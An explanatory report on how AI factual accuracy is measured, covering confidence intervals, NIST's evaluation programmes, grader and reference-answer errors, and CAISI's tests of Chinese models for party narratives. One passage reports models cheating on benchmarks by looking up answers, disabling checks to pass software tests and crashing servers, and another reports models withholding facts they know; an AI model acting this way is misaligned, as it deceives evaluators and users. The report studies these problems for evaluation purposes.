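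Most models fall somewhere between always repeating themselves and varying at random. The variation in the marks has two parts: differences between questions, because some are harder for the model, and inconsistency within a question, because the model may answer it differently each time. Asking five times averages out the second part but not the first. The table gives the correct margins for three models that all score 80%:

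| How the model behaves | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer every time | about ±0 | ±5.5 |
| Half the variation is between questions, half within | ±1.8 | ±4.3 |
| Has an 80% chance on every question | ±2.5 | ±2.5 |

All three models pass the 77% rule if it refers to benchmark accuracy, but only the third passes if it refers to generalised accuracy, with the lower end of its range at 77.5%. This result is slightly perverse because the third model is the least consistent, and a caller who rang the helpline twice might well get different answers.

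More repeats would not help the other two models much. Asking every question 100 times would narrow the middle model's margin for generalised accuracy only to about ±3.9 points. The agency needs more questions. The model that always repeats itself would satisfy the rule with a score of 80% on about 700 questions. With only 200 questions, it would have to get 165 right, rather than the 160 that make up 80%.

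A rule that requires a model to be "at least 77% accurate, with 95% confidence" therefore also needs to specify which kind of accuracy and how to calculate the interval. Otherwise, a supplier and a buyer could both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the model passed.

### The mixed model and the study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates how able each AI model is and how difficult each question is, and treats the benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger population. In its simplest form:

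log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the probability that an AI model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Difficulty averages zero and usually follows a bell curve. The left side converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. A model with a = 1.4 has about an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, and about a 35% chance on a hard question with d = 2. To get generalised accuracy, the evaluator averages p over the whole curve of difficulties, including questions nobody has written.

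Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. They used GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (exam-style questions in several languages). All three benchmarks normally mark answers right or wrong, so the study covers accuracy, not whether models indicate when they lack an answer.

The GLMM gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. In the GPQA-Diamond results in NIST's *New Report*, a plain average with one standard error across questions gave the widest intervals for generalised accuracy. These intervals were valid but less precise than they could have been. For benchmark accuracy, the same plain average gave intervals that were much too wide. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised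 accuracy. In these pairs, one model had clearly done better on the benchmark's questions, but the evidence didn't establish that it would do better on similar ones, so a ranking that correctly recorded the test result would still be weak advice to a buyer.

The method also helps check the questions. Chemistry was harder for the models than physics or biology. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models, which may mean that different things are hard for models and for people, or that the labels were wrong.

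Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why the split in the table above matters. The models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when repeating the same question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. With the same number of questions and repeats, the estimate of generalised accuracy would therefore have a wider margin of error for the table problems than for the logic problems.

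NIST acknowledges that the GLMM's extra precision depends on extra assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data. Relying on these assumptions is reasonable for research, but in a purchasing dispute, a supplier that narrowly failed could argue that question difficulty doesn't follow a bell curve. A simpler method with a wider interval might be easier to defend there.

Whichever formula is used, a more basic problem is deciding which questions count as "similar". Generalised accuracy makes sense if the benchmark resembles a random sample from some population, but benchmark makers rarely sample that way. SimpleQA, for example, uses deliberately difficult questions, including many about Colombian municipalities. An interval from such a test is a poor guide to accuracy on the questions people ask a tax helpline. The agency would do better to draw its 200 questions at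 random from its own call records, since it would then know what population they represent. The interval would still not account for errors in the reference answers.

### Testing with people and with secret data

NIST also runs its own tests through Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme launched in May 2024 that uses human testers to find out how systems behave in realistic use. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes three levels of testing in the pilot, which concentrated on language models. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised. In red-teaming, people try to make it misbehave, and in field testing they use it in realistic scenarios. The pilot tested for problems that could arise in many sectors, including misinformation and flawed reasoning.

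Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe a system's performance. ARIA combines experts' labels with the testers' own feedback in a "measurement tree", which links an overall score to particular behaviours. NIST (2025) describes these trees as transparent and customisable. In later rounds, agencies will be able to adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. That suits an agency making its own decision, but two agencies could give the same system different scores. NIST says ARIA is not a certification programme.

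In August 2026 NIST moved further towards tailored tests with its draft TEVV-Athlon framework, named after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method by which organisations can build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. NIST (2026) took comments until 6 October. A legal pass mark, however, would normally need a common test that every supplier takes under the same conditions.

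NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. NIST (2026) tests models on "sequestered" data, which it keeps secret so that developers cannot train on it. Outside organisations can supply a dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer a model. NIST uses common metrics and publishes the scores by name, with measures of uncertainty. It eventually wants to include hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, but the first of four phases admits very few.

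None of the first three tests measures factual truthfulness. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, all of them ask a model to interpret images:

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that confine single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

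The last measure usually has separate penalties for missing an event and for raising a false alarm. Somebody at NIST has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency, a choice much like setting the penalty for wrong answers in a truthfulness test. NIST plans to add language tasks, and a federal agency could in principle supply questions from its public helpline as one of them.

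NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results on AITE's tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, though generalising may become possible in some circumstances once there are many more tasks. In the terms of NIST's statistical report, AITE can currently support claims about benchmark accuracy but hardly any about generalised accuracy across other uses. NIST also states that its reports do not endorse any product.

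The secrecy that protects AITE from contamination would make its results hard to contest if a contract ever depended on them. A supplier contesting a narrow failure would want to see the questions its model missed and their reference answers, and NIST could hardly reveal those and then reuse them.

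## Why accuracy scores are hard to compare across models

A confidence interval only accounts for chance. Two testers can both calculate it correctly and still produce scores that aren't comparable, because they used different reference answers, graders or settings. These choices sometimes determine which model ranks first.

### Wrong and outdated reference answers

If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 95%, and a slightly less accurate model that repeats the mistakes in the answer key could score higher. This matters most near the top of a ranking, where most of the answers marked wrong may actually be correct.

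Benchmark makers often keep only questions that current models get wrong, which makes the problem worse because a question with a wrong reference answer easily passes that filter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google built this way. Google sought questions that people find easy but leading models sometimes fail, and grouped them in families of one original question and several close variants. After it dropped the families that people found too hard, 251 remained. An audit then removed 115 of those (46%) because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, variants that changed the task, or problems with the AI grader.

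Having people try the questions had exposed little of this. When people got an original question wrong, a reviewer blamed the question or its reference answer in only 4 of 248 cases. (Some of the faults were in the variants, which the trial left out.)

An audit of this kind is the best known remedy, though it is expensive. It is also biased if the auditors check only the questions that models failed, because they will miss cases where a wrong reply matches a wrong reference answer.

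Reference answers also go out of date. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded replies to 22 questions by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Several also gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A tester with an equally old answer key would have marked the outdated replies right and the current ones wrong. Testers can include the date and place in each question and recheck the key regularly, but people who ask a chatbot about their benefits don't usually specify the date or which part of the UK they live in.

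### AI graders

Even with a correct reference answer, a tester has to decide whether the model's answer matches it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Key Problem". The same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising them are the same language models being evaluated. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, but they test whether a model can pick out the right answer, which is easier than producing it. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes.

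Google used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader for its benchmark, then had a rival company's model, Claude Fable 5.2, check the answers marked wrong. Claude flagged 3% of them as possibly right or defensible, which is about 0.3% of all answers. That is a low error rate, but the two best models are only half a percentage point apart. The check also left out the answers marked right, so it can't show how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

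AI graders can disagree more about style than about substance. When Kelly and colleagues had two models classify the same failed answers, the models assigned the same cause of error in 84% of cases. But Claude Fable 5.2 marked hedging in 39% of the failures by Anthropic's models, while Gemini 4 Carbon marked it in 26%. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 7% and 6%. If a truthfulness test gave credit for expressing doubt, changing the grader would move Anthropic's scores much more than OpenAI's. Claude probably applies a looser definition of hedging rather than favouring Anthropic's models, since Gemini also marked less hedging than Claude in Google's own models (10% against 14%).

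Testers can reduce these errors by publishing the grading instructions, using a second grader from another company, and having people check a sample that includes answers marked right.

### Leaked questions and looked-up answers

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the text that developers train models on. A model may then reproduce the answer to a benchmark question but do poorly on other questions about the same subject. Outsiders can rarely measure how much this adds to a score, because developers seldom publish their training data.

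Altered questions give some idea of how much recall can raise a score. In 8% of the wrong answers on Google's benchmark, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of accounting for the detail the question writer had changed. A recalled solution would have been marked correct on a test that used the original puzzle.

The usual remedy is to keep questions secret. Google published only 112 of its 544 questions, chosen so that they rank models almost exactly as the full set does (rank correlation 0.97). A model that did much better on the public questions than on the private ones would look suspicious. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test with 2,500 public questions, also has a private set for detecting such gaps, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Secrecy is limited, though,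 because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the questions there.

A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman reported on a search of CAISI's own transcripts for this and other forms of cheating. By cheating they mean that a model exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the tester implemented it. They give the share of logs in which cheating produced a successful solution, as a lower bound:

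| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

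A few tenths of a percent would hardly affect a comparison, but 4.8% could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models. Hamin and Edelman suggest that testers review transcripts with AI tools, close loopholes, and state the rules in the prompt. They also want testers to agree on what a model may do in each benchmark, so that one laboratory doesn't allow a search that another forbids.

Legitimate research is harder to separate from looking up the benchmark's answers when the questions are factual. A model that finds a tax rate on a government website is doing what a good assistant should do. If it finds the same rate in a published copy of the benchmark, the user gets the same correct answer, but the tester learns almost nothing about how the model would handle the next question.

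### Web search, prompts and reasoning effort

Switching on web search changes what a factual test measures, from how much a model remembers to how well it finds and reads sources. Search makes the short questions in SimpleQA Verified almost trivial, but it helps less reliably with news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that tests chatbots on false claims. As chatbots adopted live search, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard saw this as one cause of a rise in false answers about the news.

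*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a more recent test with better results. NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots about false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots mostly debunked them. They did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. So "AI with web search" is too broad a category to have one accuracy score. A buyer needs a test of the actual product, preferably with search both on and off, to see how much its answers depend on what it finds.

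The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. Biderman and colleagues gave several models the same science questions in two common formats. Mixtral-8x7B's score rose from 56.7% in one format to 81.3% in the other, while Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. The gap between them was therefore about 17 or 55 points, depending on the format. These models are now obsolete, and current ones are probably less sensitive to format.

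Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, is a more current source of trouble. These are average single-try scores from Google's benchmark:

| | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.3% | 91.7% |

Gemini 4 Neon is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort and behind it at the highest, but both gaps are small enough to be partly chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5's gain of 12 points is much too large to be explained by chance. Effort labels also mean different things at different companies. At "low", GPT-6.2 Astra produced an average of 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, and Gemini 4 Neon produced 787. Companies count these tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

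Testers can publish every setting and use shared defaults. Biderman and colleagues maintain lm-eval, a widely used program that supplies a default configuration for each test. Defaults don't determine which effort level is fair, so it makes sense to report scores at several levels, along with the cost of each. A purchasing rule would also have to base the score on the setting the agency will use. Otherwise a supplier could pass at the highest effort level and deliver the product at the lowest.

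### Benchmarks that become too easy

A benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score near the top. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, gives this as a reason for creating a harder test. By the time the paper appeared, leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older test of general academic knowledge.

Scores on the harder test are rising too. The best score was 48.4% in February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). By November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The test's makers required questions that a simple web search couldn't answer, but tools can help in other ways, so tool access may account for part of the rise.

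Replacing easy questions with harder ones makes the differences between models visible again, but the new scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. The same problem arises when the US institute changes the questions in its test of political narratives. Harder questions can also make the test less like ordinary use. A legal pass mark would be especially hard to maintain, because every supplier would eventually pass if the government left the test unchanged, and if it changed the questions, a score of 90% would no longer represent the same standard as when the rule took effect.

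Another option is to keep easy questions and demand that models get them right every time.

### Consistency

Most accuracy scores are averages, so they don't show whether a model would give the same answer tomorrow. As in the tax helpline example, one model may always fail the same questions while another with the same score fails different ones each time. Princeton University researchers who commented on NIST's draft guide point out that a buyer can keep the first kind of model away from the tasks it fails, but the second might fail at any task. They also found that models acting as agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service timing out, yet could fail when someone merely reworded the request.

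They ran each task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also recommend varying the wording and reporting how severe the failures are.

Google's benchmark uses both repeated and reworded questions. Each of its 136 families has four questions: the original and three variants. The testers ask each question six times, then calculate the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. They multiply the results for the four questions to get the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

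This measure is demanding. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. Its average accuracy for the family is about 96%. But there are 15 ways to draw four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only 5 of them avoid the wrong answer, so its score for the family is one third.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which requires every answer to be right. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra also grew, from 6.6 points on a single try to 29.4 points on the stricter measure. Small scoring decisions also have a larger effect on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals as failures lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

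On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall is almost entirely of the first kind. Its average accuracy is 97.8%, and its chance of getting the same question right four times in a row is 97.5%, so its results hardly vary. That consistency is convenient for a buyer, but it can't replace accuracy, because a model that repeats the same myth every time is also perfectly consistent.

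Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, for instance by miscounting objects. The 86% therefore doesn't mean that one in seven everyday answers is unreliable. Only three of the 136 families test whether a model notices that something never happened or doesn't exist. The strict measure has no human score, but people got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores.

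There is less evidence about the consistency of factual answers. Full Fact found clear failures in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The UK's Open Data Institute (ODI) reports high inconsistency on its benchmark of questions about British public services. A test like ODI's would suit a government helpline better, with Google's method of repeating and rewording each question.

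### Answers about the news

Short factual questions also miss much of what can go wrong in a longer answer. The broadcasters' study is one of the largest attempts to grade longer answers across countries. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025).

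They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31%, such as when a link didn't support the claim, and missing context was one in 14%. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. Some of these errors were basic. For example, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

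The ranking of models depends on which criteria are counted. On accuracy alone, all four assistants did about equally badly, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers. When the other criteria are included, Gemini does much worse than the rest, almost entirely because of its sourcing. It had significant problems in 76% of answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others.

The setup probably raised the number of sourcing problems, because the testers told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want regulators to act and want more control over how AI companies use their content. That interest is a reason for some caution about what the journalists called "significant", but it doesn't explain factual errors such as naming the wrong pope.

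The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, but chance alone would probably have produced a range of roughly 36% to 54%, so something else must differ. It could be the assistants' command of the language, the sources available in it, or how strict the journalists were. The study wasn't designed to compare languages, so it can't separate these explanations. A proper comparison would need native speakers to check the translations and graders from different countries to mark some of the same answers.

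The right answer to a question may depend on who is asking, even when the translation is perfect. When Radio-Canada asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT's answer described one aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico. Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT named the European Union as the main target.

The study is now old by the standards of the field, as ChatGPT still ran on GPT-4o at the time. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, though accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July 2026.

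### Questions without an agreed answer

One well-funded tester could remove many of these obstacles by running every model on the same private, audited questions, with published settings, several graders and repeated attempts. The broadcasters' results suggest where that would stop helping. These are the shares of answers with a significant problem, leaving out sourcing:

| Question | Share |
|---|---|
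| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| Is climate change getting better? | 38% |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |

The earthquake question has a true answer, but nobody knew it exactly and the official count kept changing. A benchmark could handle this better by using a dated range as the reference answer and checking whether the model says who published its figure and when.

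People who agree on all the facts about Orbán can still disagree about whether to call him a "dictator", so more careful testing won't produce a reference answer to that question. A grader can check parts of an answer, such as whether a quotation is real or whether the model attributes an opinion to the right person. Gemini, for example, falsely listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics. But somebody has to choose the standard for judging whether the whole answer is balanced or gives enough context.

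A government that wants a test it can defend in court would therefore tend to choose questions like the World Cup one. A model could pass such a test comfortably and still do badly on the political questions where people are most likely to accuse it of being untruthful.

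## What the US institute has tested

The US institute has tested models on some hard-to-grade political questions, all of them about China. Most of its other published results cover what models can do, especially in hacking, and how easily people can misuse them.

### The joint tests of 2024

The institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published two joint evaluations of American models with its British counterpart. The first, in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, in December, covered OpenAI's o1. The testers examined how well each model could help with biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also examined whether people could get round Claude's safeguards, but not o1's.

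The testers measured accuracy in a sense, because some of the biology questions had reference answers. But they wanted to know how much a model could help someone with laboratory work, so a correct answer could be worrying. Neither evaluation covered how often the models told ordinary users something false about a medicine or a tax rule. Both models are now obsolete, but the institute still concentrates on much the same subjects.

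### Two instructions about falsehood

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave two instructions about truth that are in tension. It directed NIST to remove "misinformation", a general word for falsehood, from its AI Risk Management Framework, and directed NIST's institute, by then called CAISI, to look for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points in Chinese models. The plan left CAISI to publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

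A supporter of the plan would see no contradiction here. The plan presents the removal as a matter of free speech. On that view, a government that labels its own citizens' claims "misinformation" is policing opinion, while foreign propaganda is a security problem. But most of the falsehoods a user is likely to meet, such as a wrong drug dose, are neither protected opinion nor propaganda.

The first instruction probably has little practical effect, because the framework is voluntary and "confabulation" isn't on the list of references to remove. The second instruction led to a new test.

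### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and others private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six covered areas including security and Chinese Communist Party narratives.

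Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That was true of some subjects and not of others, as these scores from a table that CAISI published in December 2025 show:

| | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Science (GPQA) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Software vulnerabilities (CVE-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.8% | 86.9% | 63.0% | 65.6% |
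| Opus 4 | 90.2% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss | 85.5% | 71.2% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.0% | 79.3% | 54.8% | 36.7% |

V3.1 was far behind the best American models at finding and exploiting software flaws. On general knowledge, the tested area closest to factual accuracy, it scored about one point below the leader and above gpt-oss. But the general knowledge tests are multiple-choice exams, and a model can do well on them and still mislead people about politics.

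NIST's headline finding from the party-narrative test was that DeepSeek's models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American models did.

### How the narrative test works

The test consisted of 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The model writes its own answers, so the grader has to recognise a party narrative however the model words it. The dataset pairs its questions with talking points, which CAISI calls "narrative flags". A model's score is the average percentage of talking points that its answer to a question aligns with.

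Suppose a question about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square has four talking points, and a model's answer endorses one of them. That answer scores 25%. If the model's answers to the other 189 questions endorse none, its overall score is about 0.13%.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives V3.1's score as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. Ticong describes these figures as shares of responses, but under CAISI's definition they are averages over talking points. A model would score 12% if it repeated every talking point on 12% of the questions and none on the rest, or if it included about one in eight talking points in every answer, which would be harder for a user to notice.

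The "four times" figure probably comes from the Chinese-language results, where 12% is at least four times the American score. In English, 5% is only about twice the American score. NIST's comparison covers all three DeepSeek models, and CAISI later called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, so the older models may have raised the ratio. The headline figure would exaggerate the problem for an agency whose staff work only in English and use V3.1.

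The difference in English may be due to chance. The margins of error are widest if every question scores either 0% or 100%. In that case, with 190 questions, V3.1's English score would be 5% ± 3 points and an American score of 2.5% would be ± 2 points, so the ranges overlap. In Chinese, V3.1's 12% ± 5 points is clearly above an American score of 3% ± 2. The real margins are probably narrower, because an answer can match only some of its talking points and because every model faced the same questions. The evidence that V3.1 repeats party narratives more than American models do is still much stronger in Chinese.

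CAISI downloaded the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, and ran them on its own machines. Ticong infers from this that the narratives come from the models themselves and not from a filter on DeepSeek's online service. Because CAISI ran the models itself, the scores don't describe DeepSeek's own app, which could censor more.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reports that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the results would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. As its title suggests, that bill targets a named company rather than models above a certain score. A measurement can therefore help bring about a binding rule even if the rule doesn't use it as a test.

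### A larger question set

CAISI used the narrative test again in November 2025, on Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. It aligned with very few in Spanish or Arabic.

The language gap is large enough that an English-only test would have missed most of the problem. Moonshot has more reason to control what its model says in Chinese, since Chinese rules on political content are aimed at the Chinese public. The model's Chinese training text probably also contains more of the government's official position.

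Kimi K2 Thinking's score for repeating party narratives in Chinese was about twice DeepSeek V3.1's 12%. CAISI warns that the new scores aren't directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because it had since enlarged the set of questions and talking points.

Adding questions can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. If a model scores 12% on the original 190 questions and 30% on 190 new ones, its overall score rises to 21%. Adding talking points can also lower a score. An answer that endorses one of two talking points scores 50%, but if the testers add two more that it doesn't endorse, it scores 25%.

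CAISI dealt with this by showing several models' scores on the enlarged question set. In Chinese, R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking. V3.1 isn't on the chart, so it can't be validly compared with Kimi. If a purchasing rule had excluded models that score above 15%, the imaginary model above would have gone from acceptable to banned only because the government added questions.

### Truthfulness, censorship or political alignment

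NIST described the narratives in the DeepSeek evaluation as "inaccurate and misleading". In the Kimi evaluation, CAISI called the measure a "CCP alignment score" and said that a higher score meant "more censored". Inaccuracy, alignment and censorship often occur together, but they are different properties. Here are four possible replies to a question about the 1989 crackdown:

| Reply | Asserts a falsehood | Matches a talking point | Withholds important facts |
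|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a false official claim | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Says only that the government restored order | Not strictly | Yes | Yes |
| Declines to answer | No | No | Yes |
| Describes the killings but gives ten times the true death toll | Yes | No | No |

CAISI's score follows the middle column, so it is best described as measuring political alignment. It overlaps with truthfulness to the extent that the talking points are false. If the testers included only false ones, a high score would be good evidence that a model asserts a particular kind of falsehood. The word "misleading" suggests that they may also have included true statements, which can mislead by omission.

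Taken literally, CAISI's definition scores a refusal at 0%, because a model that declines to answer aligns with no talking points. A model that refused every question about China would therefore look completely uncensored. The MASK honesty test shares this weakness, because it doesn't penalize refusals either.

Attribution is another difficulty. A good answer about Taiwan will often say what Beijing claims, and a careless grader could mistake reporting the claim for agreeing with it.

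Grading answers fact by fact avoids much of this. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses questions on 12 sensitive Chinese topics and a list of true facts. An AI grader marks whether each answer mentions, omits or contradicts each fact. Only contradictions would breach a strict duty not to assert falsehoods. Omissions are weaker evidence because a model may leave out a fact through censorship, ignorance or lack of space.

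The same researchers also show that Chinese models often leave out facts they have learned. The researchers elicited these facts by, for example, writing the first words of a reply and letting the model continue it. The strongest techniques also worked on DeepSeek R1. So at least some of the false answers are probably dishonest rather than mistaken. CAISI's score can't distinguish a dishonest model from one that learned only the official version.

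Testers who count refusals and evasions get much higher failure rates. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Only 17% to 41% of the answers were balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Aleph Alpha and CAISI tested different models with different questions, but Aleph Alpha's failure rates of 59% to 83% are probably so much higher mainly because it set a stricter standard.

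For *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the testing company Vals AI asked models hundreds of questions and placed each model on a scale of "pro-China lean" from −1 to 1. Some questions were about facts and others about opinions or values, so the score doesn't measure truth alone. A reply leans towards China if, for instance, it agrees with official positions or describes the government in a way that is positive "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Stating that perspective helps readers who don't share it interpret the score. Ozerov found that some Chinese models criticise the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and pointed to documentation by the United Nations and others.

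### Criticisms of the test

Eric Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored open models and so has a stake in the argument, attacked the evaluation as political in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. His best objection is that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. The American models answered the same questions, but those questions were about China, so their low scores show that they seldom repeat Beijing's narratives but not whether they repeat Washington's.

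*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used a symmetrical test, matching 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party with parallels from other countries. For example, it paired the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 Kent State shootings, and the detentions in Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese version but not the parallel. Gemini 3.1 Flash, the Western control model, answered all 64 prompts neutrally.

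This is decent evidence that the Chinese models don't simply avoid the subject of atrocities in general. But "at least one" is a low bar when the researchers tried many models, and they used only one Western control. The American parallels are also fairly easy, because the US government apologised for the internment decades ago and an American developer has no reason to hide it. A harder test would ask about well-established facts that the current American government disputes, but a federal institute that answers to the Commerce Department would find those questions awkward to write.

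Hartford also argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this isn't a security vulnerability. That may be right about security, but a false answer that comes innocently from training data still doesn't help a user who wants a true one.

The objection to private benchmarks is stronger for this test than for most because the subject is political, and outsiders need to see the talking points to judge whether each one is false. Secret questions make sense in mathematics, where few people would dispute the reference answers. A tester could release a sample and keep the rest secret, as Google did with its benchmark.

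Hartford also complains that CAISI left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, but overlooks gpt-oss, an American model whose weights anyone can download. A French model such as Mistral's would still have been useful in the narrative test, because it could have shown whether low scores are specific to American models or normal outside China.

Hartford is right that people who run DeepSeek's model on their own computers send no data to China. The narratives are still in the downloaded weights, though later developers may be able to remove them. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused political questions or gave answers that flattered China. CTGT had suspected that the new model would inherit some of this behavior, but the findings undercut the fear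 that Chinese open models will spread Chinese political ideas. If developers can remove the narratives, a poor score for a DeepSeek model is weak evidence about an American product built from it.

### The 2026 reports

CAISI's reports on newer Chinese models have moved away from the subject:

| Model | Published | Main subjects | Party-narrative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capabilities, cost, security, adoption | Yes |
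| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capabilities, adoption | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capabilities, cost | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capabilities, agent security, safeguards | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | None |
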